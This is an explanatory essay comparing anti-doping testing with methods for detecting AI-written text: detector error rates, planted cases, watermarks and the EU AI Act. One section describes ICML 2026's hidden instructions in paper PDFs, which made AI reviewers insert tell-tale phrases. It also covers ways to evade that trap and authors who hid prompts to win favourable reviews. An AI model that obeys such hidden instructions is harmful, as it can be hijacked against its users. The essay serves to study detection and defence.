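About 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI in early 2025. Nearly all of these policies required disclosure, and only 27 journals banned AI outright. AI text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy, and He and Bu conclude that the policies have not restrained AI use.

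This conclusion is tentative, partly because almost all the journals that required disclosure allowed AI for writing and editing, so their authors had little reason to use it less. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers. Nor could they separate polishing from ghostwriting, a distinction many of the rules depend on.

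The policies look much less effective when judged by disclosure. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing. By the first quarter of 2025 the rate had risen to 0.43%, but the estimated AI share was about 40 times as high, which He and Bu describe as one disclosing paper for every 40 with statistical signs of AI use.

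The 40 to 1 ratio doesn't measure how often authors broke the rules. Some of those papers appeared in journals that didn't require disclosure, and some authors may have used AI only for minor corrections that their journal exempted. The search may also have missed disclosures, since it covered the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals ask for a separate statement just before the references or a note in the submission system. Still, these problems would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

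He and Bu think journals' policies may be encouraging some authors to disclose, because disclosure is rising, but their data offer little support for this. About two-thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, roughly the same as the share of journals that had one. If policies prompted disclosure, one would expect the share of papers to be larger. He and Bu suggest that some authors may not know the rules well, and others may fear that declaring AI use will make editors and reviewers doubt their work.

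Authors declared AI use in 5.7% of the manuscripts they submitted to 49 biomedical journals in 2024, according to AlFayyad and colleagues. That is more than 50 times the 0.1% that He and Bu found in published papers, although the two figures come from different journals and count different kinds of statement. The gap suggests that journals can get more declarations by asking authors about AI use on a form. Even so, 5.7% is well below the AI share that He and Bu estimate for the literature as a whole.

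#### Adding up verdicts on single texts

Another way to measure a collection is to run an AI-text detector over every document and count the flags. Pangram Labs, a company that sells such a detector, did this with about 75,800 peer reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, and classified 21% of them as fully AI-written. The company benefits from alarming results, so its error rates matter. Anyone who knows those rates can correct the count by rearranging the equation for the share flagged:

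prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, for example, a flagged share of 21% implies that AI wrote about 25% of the reviews. If the detector made no errors, the share would be 21%. These two estimates for the conference are close, but in the first case the detector would have wrongly flagged about 570 human-written reviews. As with Serrano's midterm, the evidence about the group is strong, but the evidence against any one person in it is much weaker.

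Correcting for detector error works badly when flags are rare. If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.2% of a collection, most of its flags may be mistakes, and a small error in the assumed false-positive rate greatly changes the estimate.

These estimates can also become too low as AI text changes, although nobody has much reason to evade them deliberately. A student who rewords an AI essay to avoid being caught by a lecturer also removes the vocabulary the estimates rely on, so the figure for the whole university falls too. New AI models can have the same effect because each has its own favourite words. A mixture model built on ChatGPT's habits in 2023 will gradually miss more AI text unless researchers rebuild it. The athletes' survey doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't rely on recognising signs of doping, but it does depend on athletes following the instructions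 and answering truthfully.

### Planting known cases

Researchers can create cases of cheating themselves and count how many the system catches. This measures the detection rate directly, without estimating how many people cheat.

In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted answers written by GPT-4, then a leading model, to the university's own online exams in five undergraduate psychology modules, using invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, raised no concern about 94% of the AI scripts and specifically mentioned AI for only 3%. The AI scripts also earned higher marks on average than those of real students, except in the final-year module.

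Nobody had warned the markers in the experiment, and markers are probably more alert now. On the other hand, GPT-4 is several generations old, and the researchers submitted its answers unedited. A student who edits the text would be harder to catch, while one who leaves in a chatbot's preamble would be easier to catch.

A detection rate of 6% is also too low for a university to reliably estimate the number of AI scripts from the number reported. Suppose markers report 12 scripts out of 1,000. If they never accuse an honest student, the equation above gives 200 AI scripts. If they wrongly report 1% of honest students, it gives 40. To choose between these, a university would need to know how often markers suspect honest students. It could find out by planting human scripts, written under supervision, as well as AI ones.

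WADA already tests anti-doping laboratories by sending them urine samples that it knows to be clean or doped. In a blind test, the laboratory knows it is being tested but not what the samples contain. In a double-blind test, the samples arrive among those of athletes, so the staff can't give them special attention. This matters because people work more carefully when they know they are being tested. WADA can suspend a laboratory for a false report of doping.

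Independent researchers have used the same approach. Lundby and colleagues (2008) injected eight volunteers with the blood-boosting hormone EPO and sent their urine to two WADA-accredited laboratories, which didn't know which samples came from the treatment period. While the volunteers were on a high dose, one laboratory reported EPO use in all eight and the other in none, although it considered most of the samples suspicious. At a lower dose, the first laboratory caught only a few cases and the second still caught none. Both laboratories were using the same test, and athletes who knew about the lower dose could have used it to reduce their chance of being caught. Laboratories have improved their EPO tests since then.

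A laboratory can find a drug only if officials collect urine while traces remain. If they reach one doper in ten at the right time and the laboratory detects 95% of those, the system catches 9.5% of dopers. Planted samples measure only the laboratory's detection rate, not how many athletes avoid the official or stop taking the drug a week before the race. The Reading researchers tested more of the process, because their scripts went through the same online system as everyone else's and to the usual markers. Sports authorities can't easily do the same, because they would have to recruit competing athletes to dope.

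## Testing the finished work for traces of AI

Anti-doping laboratories most easily detect drugs that the human body never makes, such as the steroid in Chaudhary's case. Chemists run a urine extract through a mass spectrometer and compare the masses it measures with the pattern from a known sample of the drug. The liver may convert most of a steroid into other compounds within days, so chemists look for those breakdown products too.

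The bioengineer Russ explains that drugs that copy natural molecules are harder to detect. A dose of human growth hormone looks much like the body's own, so laboratories may have to look for a disturbed balance between the hormone's natural variants.

### Testosterone, which every sample contains

Testosterone is the best-studied of these harder cases. Every urine sample contains some, and the amount varies so much between people that a high reading proves little. Laboratories therefore compare it with epitestosterone, a related compound that the body normally releases in similar amounts. Injecting testosterone does not raise epitestosterone, so the ratio of the two (T/E) rises. *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* describes screening rules under which samples with a ratio of 4 or more were sent for closer analysis.

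The ratio can wrongly suggest doping or fail to detect it. Some men have a naturally high ratio, and alcohol can raise it temporarily. Piper, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon isotope ratios of endogenous steroids found in human serum*, warn of many such confounding factors. Other men, many of them East Asian, carry a gene variant that keeps most testosterone out of their urine, so their ratio can stay below 4 even after a testosterone injection. Laboratories now judge the ratio against limits based on the athlete's own earlier samples and follow up a suspicious result with a second test.

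That test measures the steroid's carbon, which has two stable forms, carbon-12 and the heavier carbon-13. Manufacturers usually make testosterone from plants such as soya, which contain a little less carbon-13 than the average human diet, so the drug has less than the body's own testosterone. According to *Supercritical Fluid Chromatography for Expedited Sample Clean‐Up in Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry*, chemists purify each steroid, convert it to carbon dioxide and measure the proportion of the two forms.

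Diet also affects carbon isotope ratios. Strahm, Emery and colleagues (2009), in *Detection of testosterone administration based on the carbon isotope ratio profiling*, tested professional footballers in six countries and found that the ratios varied with the local diet. Laboratories therefore compare the ratios of two steroids from the same person. Diet changes the ratio in both, but doping with testosterone changes it in androsterone, a breakdown product of testosterone, and not in pregnanediol, which comes from a different hormone.

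Chemists express carbon-13 content as a deviation from a standard, in parts per thousand. Suppose a clean athlete's pregnanediol measures −21 and androsterone −22, a gap of 1. If the athlete uses manufactured testosterone, the androsterone might fall to −26 while the pregnanediol stays at −21. The gap is then 5, and a gap above about 3 suggests a drug.

Judging an essay by its wording is like relying on the T/E ratio alone. The carbon test succeeded because manufactured testosterone also differs from the natural kind in a way that doesn't depend on the amount present. Plain text has only its wording, so a sentence is identical whether a student or a chatbot wrote it.

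### How AI-text detectors work

The older detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model produces text by estimating, at each point, how likely every possible next word is. A detector can run a finished essay through such a model and record the probability the model gave to each word that actually appears. The usual summary is called perplexity. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

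perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity, which means the text is predictable, suggests AI. If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8, so the text was about as predictable as a choice among three equally likely words each time. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05, the perplexity is about 11.9. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", how much predictability varies through the text, since people tend to mix plain sentences with surprising ones.

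This method penalises people who write predictably for innocent reasons. Someone writing in a second language may rely on common words and familiar sentence structures. In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam.

Newer detectors learn the difference from examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how Pangram Labs trained a neural network on pairs of texts. For each human text, the company had an AI system write a "mirror" on the same subject and of similar length. The network could not tell the two apart by subject, so it had to learn differences in how they were written. The company then ran the network over a very large collection of human writing and added the texts it wrongly flagged, along with their mirrors, to the training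 set. Repeating this step, called hard negative mining, reduces false positives on the kinds of human writing that most resemble AI. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, the company's notes on a later version, report no false positives on the 91 exam essays.

General-purpose AI models have recently become about as good at detecting AI text as specialised detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a document and simply asked them to judge who wrote it. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was right only 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. On a larger collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers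 works for Pangram, but the comparison doesn't favour the company, since it suggests that customers could get similar results from a general model for much less money.

The general models also explain their verdicts, but their reasons can be poor. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots existed. When it used this argument on human work that an AI had reworded, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

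### How often detectors are wrong

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, with RoBERTa, a free detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The test used 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, CVs and excerpts from novels. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

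Detectors give each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score counts as AI. With the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed (range across the four AI models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

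RoBERTa missed almost no AI text because it labeled nearly everything as AI. The same score also means different things on different detectors, so comparing them at a single threshold isn't quite fair. Jabarian and Imas therefore set a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate the user will accept, adjusted each detector's threshold to meet it, and compared how much AI text each one missed. Pangram was the only detector that could meet a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

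The table helps explain why the other detectors performed poorly. A 0.5% cap on false flags allows 9 in 1,992 passages, and GPTZero made about 14. Moving its threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 made no difference, because it gave almost every passage a score close to 0 or 1. Originality.ai met the cap easily but missed over a third of the text written by one of the AI models.

This was a careful comparison, but it is weaker evidence about universities than the percentages suggest. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, some so old-fashioned that they contained no full stops, and a detector should easily tell those from a chatbot's prose. The sample included no student essays or scientific papers. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds for the caps on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it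 would on new text. The detectors did worse on short texts, and among human restaurant reviews of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% and GPTZero 3.3%.

After a commercial tool rewrote AI text to make it look human, GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI passages in most categories. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones.

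#### When the AI imitates a particular writer

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran a newer test that also included scientific writing. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all published before 2022, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, three leading AI models each wrote one passage in response to a short, plain request, such as a story about a lost dog, and another imitating the author's style. This produced 297 AI passages of each kind.

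| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed (of 99) | 25 (25%) | 24 (24%) | 29 (29%) |

The detectors caught almost every passage written from a plain prompt, so a student who pastes in a question and hands in the answer is now easy to catch. But they missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Google's Gemini wrote, although 33 is a small sample. Scientific prose may be harder to classify because its conventions leave less room for personal style.

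Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed", meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. Counting it as a catch would reduce Pangram's miss rate on the imitations from 10% to 6%, and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. The models may have been trained on these well-known authors' work, and might imitate an unknown student less convincingly. But Epoch AI didn't test text that people had edited by hand, so its figures don't cover everything a determined cheat might do.

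#### The maker's own figures

Pangram makes much stronger claims for its latest detector. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one error in 24,000 documents, and reports that the detector misses 0.34% of AI text. Both figures come from the company's own benchmarks, as The Decoder notes in *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), published on the blog of a company that sells AI writing software, reports that Pangram measured false positives on a million English web texts. At the stated rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 41 of them.

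Epoch AI's 495 passages were too few to confirm such a low rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a later and larger outside test, in which Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common. At the company's claimed rate, it would flag about one on average, so the result is consistent with the claim.

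The claim about missed AI text is less well supported. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 missed about 3% of fully AI-written documents, roughly nine times the company's figure for Pangram 4. Pangram also misses more AI text in languages other than English. Kharisma reports that, by the company's own count, Pangram misses 5.3% of AI text in Urdu. In the study of web pages, it missed 29% of non-English AI text.

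In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), the linguist Emily M. Bender objects that Pangram publishes case studies that report only missed texts or only false positives. A detector that called every text human would have a perfect false-positive rate. The first objection matters less when the same detector does well on both measures at the same threshold. Her more serious objection is to Pangram's report of no errors on 25,996 student essays, because a perfect score often means that the test material was in the training data.

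Almost every test of false positives has this weakness to some degree. Researchers use writing from before ChatGPT because they can be sure people wrote it, but detector companies can train on those texts when they are public. Old university applications are a better test because they are not normally public. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that training on the test texts doesn't fully explain the low rates. But the rates were much higher when the researchers also counted verdicts of "mixed" as AI use.

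A low false-positive rate in one population may not carry over to another, as with the footballers' diets. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that a detector wrongly flagged 76 of every 1,000 human-written Kazakh passages. When the researchers reset its threshold using other human-written Kazakh texts, the rate fell to 8 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 1 to 37). A university could do the same with its own students' essays from before 2022.

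### Human writing that AI has edited

The texts discussed so far were written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, but much real use falls in between. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change a text the user had supplied. AI-edited texts are hard to detect, partly for the reason given in the title of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). AI editing still leaves some signs. For example, "notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human ones, but like "pivotal" it proves little about any single text.

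Researchers don't agree on how much AI editing a detector should flag. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through an AI model as AI prose, even in a set where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, or about 10 words in a 500-word essay. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain level. Because these definitions conflict, Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of that part of their comparison.

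The choice of definition matters a great deal to a student whose teacher allows copy-editing. By Pangram's own figures, as Kharisma reports them, its latest detector labels only 0.01% of AI-polished student writing as fully AI, down from 0.18% for the previous version. But these figures exclude lesser flags, so a teacher who treats every flag as proof of ghostwriting could still accuse students who used AI only to polish their writing. A formal style may also affect the score. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram tended to give higher scores to texts with more long words and more academic vocabulary (correlations of 0.34 and 0.35 in a collection from 2023–2025). These correlations are modest, and may arise only because the AI-refined texts in the collection contained more such words.

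Judging the ideas separately from the wording could help. Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a document's content. In the 860-document sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99% of the texts that AI had only worded, and to AI in 89% of the fully AI-written texts. This suggests it could often distinguish a student who asked a chatbot to improve an essay from one who asked it to write the essay, although it would miss about one in ten of the latter.

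In the reverse case, where a person rewrites a chatbot's ideas in their own words, Fable 5.2 was right 98% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. The test texts were short stories, and a model may find it easier to recognise a chatbot's typical plot than its typical argument about a topic such as the causes of the First World War. Students also develop ideas in conversation with a chatbot, so it may not be clear who had the idea.

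### Designer drugs and new AI models

Laboratories can also miss a drug because they don't know to look for it. Around 2000, a Californian company called BALCO began supplying athletes with tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a steroid that no pharmaceutical company had sold. Laboratories screened samples for a list of known compounds that didn't include THG, and their standard sample preparation also broke it down. Users tested negative until 2003, when a coach sent officials a used syringe. Chemists worked out the drug's structure from the syringe's contents and developed a test within months.

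Testers can catch unknown steroids by looking for their effect. Scientists have engineered cells that respond to any compound that acts on the body's testosterone receptor, whatever its structure. But such a test shows only that something in the sample acts like a steroid, and chemists still have to identify it.

New AI models create a similar problem for detector companies. The free detector in Jabarian and Imas's study was trained on GPT-2 text, and on text from 2025 models it was often no better than chance at scoring an AI passage above a human one. To keep up, companies have to collect text from each new model and retrain their detectors. Masrour and colleagues list better detection of Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4 among the improvements in Pangram 3.3. Kharisma reports that Pangram 3.3.2 missed 5.1% of text from Google's Gemini models, and that Pangram 4 reduced this to 0.5%.

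Text from new AI models is easier to detect than THG was, though. Companies train their chatbots in similar ways, so the chatbots' writing shares many stylistic features. Pangram 3.3, which had been updated for Claude 4.7, caught all 99 of the plainly prompted passages that Epoch AI obtained from the later Claude Opus 4.8. Detector companies can also get text from a new model on the day of its release, whereas the anti-doping chemists had to wait for a syringe containing THG.

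Retraining can also introduce new errors. Pangram acknowledged that version 3.3 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to flag human writing that had gone through Google Translate. A university that checked its detector's error rates last year therefore can't assume they still hold, even if the product has the same name.

People adapt too, and a detector's results may not show how. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* describes a professor's check of about 50 written responses per term from a university course. Pangram flagged none of the 278 sampled from before ChatGPT's release. It flagged 42% in autumn 2025 and 6% the following spring, once students knew about the checks. Many students may have gone back to writing their own responses, as the professor wanted. Others may have kept using AI and become better at hiding it, and Pangram would label their work human too.

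## Marking documents and AI output in advance

AI-text detectors and the carbon test for testosterone look for traces that AI use and doping leave naturally. Another approach is to plant a mark that shows up only if someone uses AI. The organisers of one conference have marked the papers they send to reviewers this way, and AI companies mark the text their models produce.

### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

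Reviewers for ICML, the machine-learning conference, had each agreed to one of two policies, and those under Policy A had promised not to use AI. Nobody who strongly preferred the looser Policy B had to work under Policy A. ICML's *LLM Policy* excused inadvertent use, such as AI built into a web search or spelling checker.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible on the page but readable by an AI model, to include both phrases in any review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and asked for a review would probably get one containing both. The organisers searched each Policy A review for its paper's pair, and a person read every match in case the reviewer was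 only pointing out the hidden text.

The ICML organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML expects authors to review other people's papers in return for having their own considered, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing on those terms. The organisers rejected the 497 papers these reviewers had submitted, about 2% of all submissions, so any co-authors lost their papers too. They also deleted the flagged reviews and removed from the pool 51 of the 506 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews. Intent didn't matter, just as it doesn't when a steroid is found in a urine sample. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the reviewers' motives or the quality of the reviews.

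#### Why a chance match is so unlikely

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion different pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so a human review that happens to contain two of the phrases has a one in 14.4 billion chance of containing the right two.

A long review might contain more than two dictionary phrases. Six would make 15 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the right pair is 15 in 14.4 billion, or about one in a billion. The flagged reviews were about 1% of the total, so ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews. If people had written all of them, with six dictionary phrases in each, the chance of even one false match would be about 80,000 in a billion, or 0.00008. ICML's figure for the Policy A reviews is 0.0001.

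This calculation doesn't depend on how people write. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the source of the method, proves that the limit on false flags holds for any human-written review, because the organisers pick the phrases at random, without regard to the reviewer. Someone whose prose resembles a chatbot's is no more likely to match than anyone else. The makers of an AI-text detector can only measure its false-positive rate on samples of human writing, whereas ICML could set its rate in advance by choosing a large enough dictionary.

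Rao and colleagues checked this method for false matches on 10,022 reviews from the 2021 ICLR conference, which predate ChatGPT. In one version, a hidden instruction directs the AI to include an invented citation, made from one of 9,999 surnames and one of 11 years, so there are 109,989 possible citations. The reviews contained about 320 citations that were on this list. Each had a 1 in 109,989 chance of being the one drawn for its paper, so the expected number of false matches was about 0.003, and there were none.

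A short list makes false matches much more likely. Another version drew one term from a list of 1,000 rare technical terms, but the average human review contained 4.6 of the listed terms. About 0.4% of reviews matched by chance, which would wrongly flag about 40 reviews at a conference with 10,000.

#### What the method misses

Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers found that most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. That rate applies to reviewers who upload the paper and copy out the answer. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method is easy to get round and may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". Although news of the hidden text was public for almost the whole review period, the method still caught 506 people, so presumably many of them hadn't heard about it or hadn't read what they submitted.

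Rao and colleagues tested several ways to evade the method, using AI models from 2024 and early 2025. When a second model paraphrased the review, the invented citation survived in 94% to 100% of cases, probably because models tend to preserve references, but a prescribed opening phrase never survived. GPT-4o found the citation instruction 19% of the time when asked whether a paper contained hidden text.

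The instruction usually sat on the last page, so cutting off that page would remove it. Moving the instruction to the middle of the paper prevented this but made it less effective. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 87% to 46% with one way of hiding the text and from 80% to 21% with another, although the samples were small. None of these tests covered a reviewer who reads the AI's draft and deletes a reference that looks out of place.

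The method may also stop working, whatever reviewers do, because AI companies are trying to make their models ignore instructions hidden in documents. Security specialists call such instructions "prompt injection" and treat them as an attack, because criminals can use them to hijack an AI system that reads a web page or an email. Each improvement in the models' defenses will make ICML's method less effective.

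#### Objections to the hidden text

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, adopted the method later in 2026, and some of its reviewers complained. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who wrote that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. The objection has some force, but hundreds of ICML's reviewers did act in bad faith, and anti-doping officials show much more distrust when they watch athletes give urine samples.

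A more practical objection is that hidden text can lead reviewers to penalise innocent authors. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word files, which makes some of the hidden text visible. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, and withdrew the rejection only after finding similar text in a second paper. His suspicion was reasonable, since authors have hidden instructions in papers to get favourable reviews from chatbots. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who never mentioned it could still have marked a paper down. ICML's figure of 0.0001 covers only false accusations against reviewers, not harm to authors.

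Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed for NeurIPS, and in the reviewers' copy of her own. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as an example of the phrases. Ordinary phrases like this are harmless if every paper has its own random selection, but if several papers share the same phrases, a reviewer who habitually uses them could match repeatedly, and the proof no longer applies. Outsiders can't check whether each paper had its own selection, because the organisers declined to discuss details that would make the method less effective if known.

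Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and one of Rao's co-authors, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of copied AI reviews. Enforcement may still change which policy reviewers choose, because the organisers searched only for breaches of Policy A. A reviewer who fears being caught next year can ask for Policy B.

### Watermarks in AI output

ICML could plant marks because it supplied the file every reviewer worked from. But if a student types a one-line essay question into a chatbot, any instruction the teacher hid in the assignment sheet is lost. AI companies are better placed to add a mark because every answer passes through their software.

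*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic method for watermarking AI text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token in its vocabulary a score, from which it calculates that token's probability of coming next. To add a watermark, the software feeds the previous token and a secret key into a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, with a new split for each new token. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.

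The bonus has a large effect only when several words are plausible. Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely, and only "big" is green. A bonus of 2 raises the probability of "big" from 50% to about 88%, and readers notice nothing unusual because either word would have been natural. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% probability after "Barack", that probability falls only to about 99.3%, even when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green.

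Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. A person writing without AI doesn't know the lists, so if a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, about a quarter of that person's tokens will be green by chance. The test measures how far a text departs from this. If *T* is the number of tokens, *G* the number that are green and γ the green share of the vocabulary, then

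z = (*G* − γ*T*) ÷ √(*T* × γ × (1 − γ))

One of the paper's examples is a passage of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. A human writer would use 9 green tokens on average, but the passage contained 28. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.6, so z = 19 ÷ 2.6, or about 7.3.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating any z above 4 as a watermark, and calculate that human text will exceed this about 3 times in 100,000, but that figure is an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that using a z-score produces more false positives than expected, and an exact calculation for 36 tokens gives about 9 in 100,000. The evidence in the example is still overwhelming, since the exact chance of human text having 28 or more green tokens is about one in 20 billion.

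In the 2023 experiments, 98.4% of watermarked passages of about 200 tokens were detected using a threshold of z > 4. Most of the passages missed were predictable text, such as text the model had memorised. The watermark is also weaker in computer code and standard mathematical arguments, because they leave less choice of wording, and a multiple-choice answer can't be watermarked.

Someone writing in a second language, whose plain vocabulary might mislead an AI-text detector, has no special reason to worry about this test. The one exception is that if a person repeats a phrase many times and its second word happens to be green, the count will be too high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

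#### Editing and rewriting

Light editing doesn't remove the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text from a model that uses only green tokens, with half the vocabulary green. A cheat who knows the lists changes 200 tokens. Each change can make both the changed token and the next one red, because each token determines the list for the next. That leaves at least 600 green tokens, which give a z of about 6.3, still well above the detection threshold of 4. Removing the watermark takes changes to roughly a quarter of the tokens, and more for someone who doesn't know the lists.

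But a student doesn't have to make those changes by hand, because an AI model without a watermark can reword the whole essay in seconds, replacing most of the tokens. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), OpenAI gave this kind of tampering as one reason for holding back a text watermark it had developed. The company also worried that a watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI.

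### Who marks AI text, and what the law requires

In November 2025 Google was the only one of eight leading AI developers known to mark its models' text, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its system, SynthID, also marks text by influencing the choice of tokens. OpenAI has used SynthID in its images since May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. In August 2026 Anthropic began marking the text of its newly released Claude models worldwide. InfoQ (2026) describes Anthropic's system as similar to the green lists and says the mark doesn't identify the customer.

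The main reason for the change is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. It applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). By the end of July, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to the European Commission.

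The EU AI Act requires AI companies to mark their systems' output. A student who hands in marked text doesn't break the law, but the mark may give a teacher evidence of AI use. That evidence is weak when the teacher allows copy-editing. The Act exempts AI that only proofreads, but *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude's watermark also flags text Claude has only proofread. Many users were upset when Anthropic published the details, according to Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026).

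Teachers may be unable to check for the watermark. In December 2026, when the law began to apply to older systems, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reported that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had produced a text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public.

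Companies have reason to be cautious about such tools, because a cheat with access to an open detector could keep rewording an essay until it passed. Someone with the key could write a text full of green words and attribute it to an innocent person. But a detector that only a few approved users can reach, as Google's was in late 2025, doesn't help a lecturer with a suspicious essay. A provider could instead keep its models' answers and search them for a match, though that would mean storing its customers' conversations.

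#### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to watermark. The watermark comes from the software that draws each token, not from the model itself, so people who run a model on their own computers can leave that step out.

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, and the EU can require those companies to add a watermark. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) describes a scenario in which a hundred companies offer the same model, each with its own secret key. Someone checking a suspicious text would have to try a hundred detectors, and each additional test would raise the risk of a false match. If each test has a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a hundred independent tests have a combined rate of about 3 in 1,000. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays would falsely flag about 30.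 Avoiding this would require a stricter detection threshold, which would miss more AI text.

### Preparing a drug test before the drug is on sale

Anti-doping officials have also sought help from the companies that make the products they want to detect. Before the 2002 Winter Olympics, they secretly developed a urine test for Aranesp, a new blood-boosting drug, with help from its manufacturer, Amgen. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that athletes apparently didn't expect the test and that one Spanish and two Russian skiers were disqualified.

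The best-known example is CERA, a long-lasting version of EPO that the Swiss company Roche sells as Mircera to treat anaemia in kidney patients. According to German Sport University Cologne's *CERA (Mircera®)*, Roche attached a large molecule to EPO, which raised its half-life from 4–12 hours to about 133 hours. The kidneys also release less of it into urine, and there were rumours that urine tests couldn't detect it.

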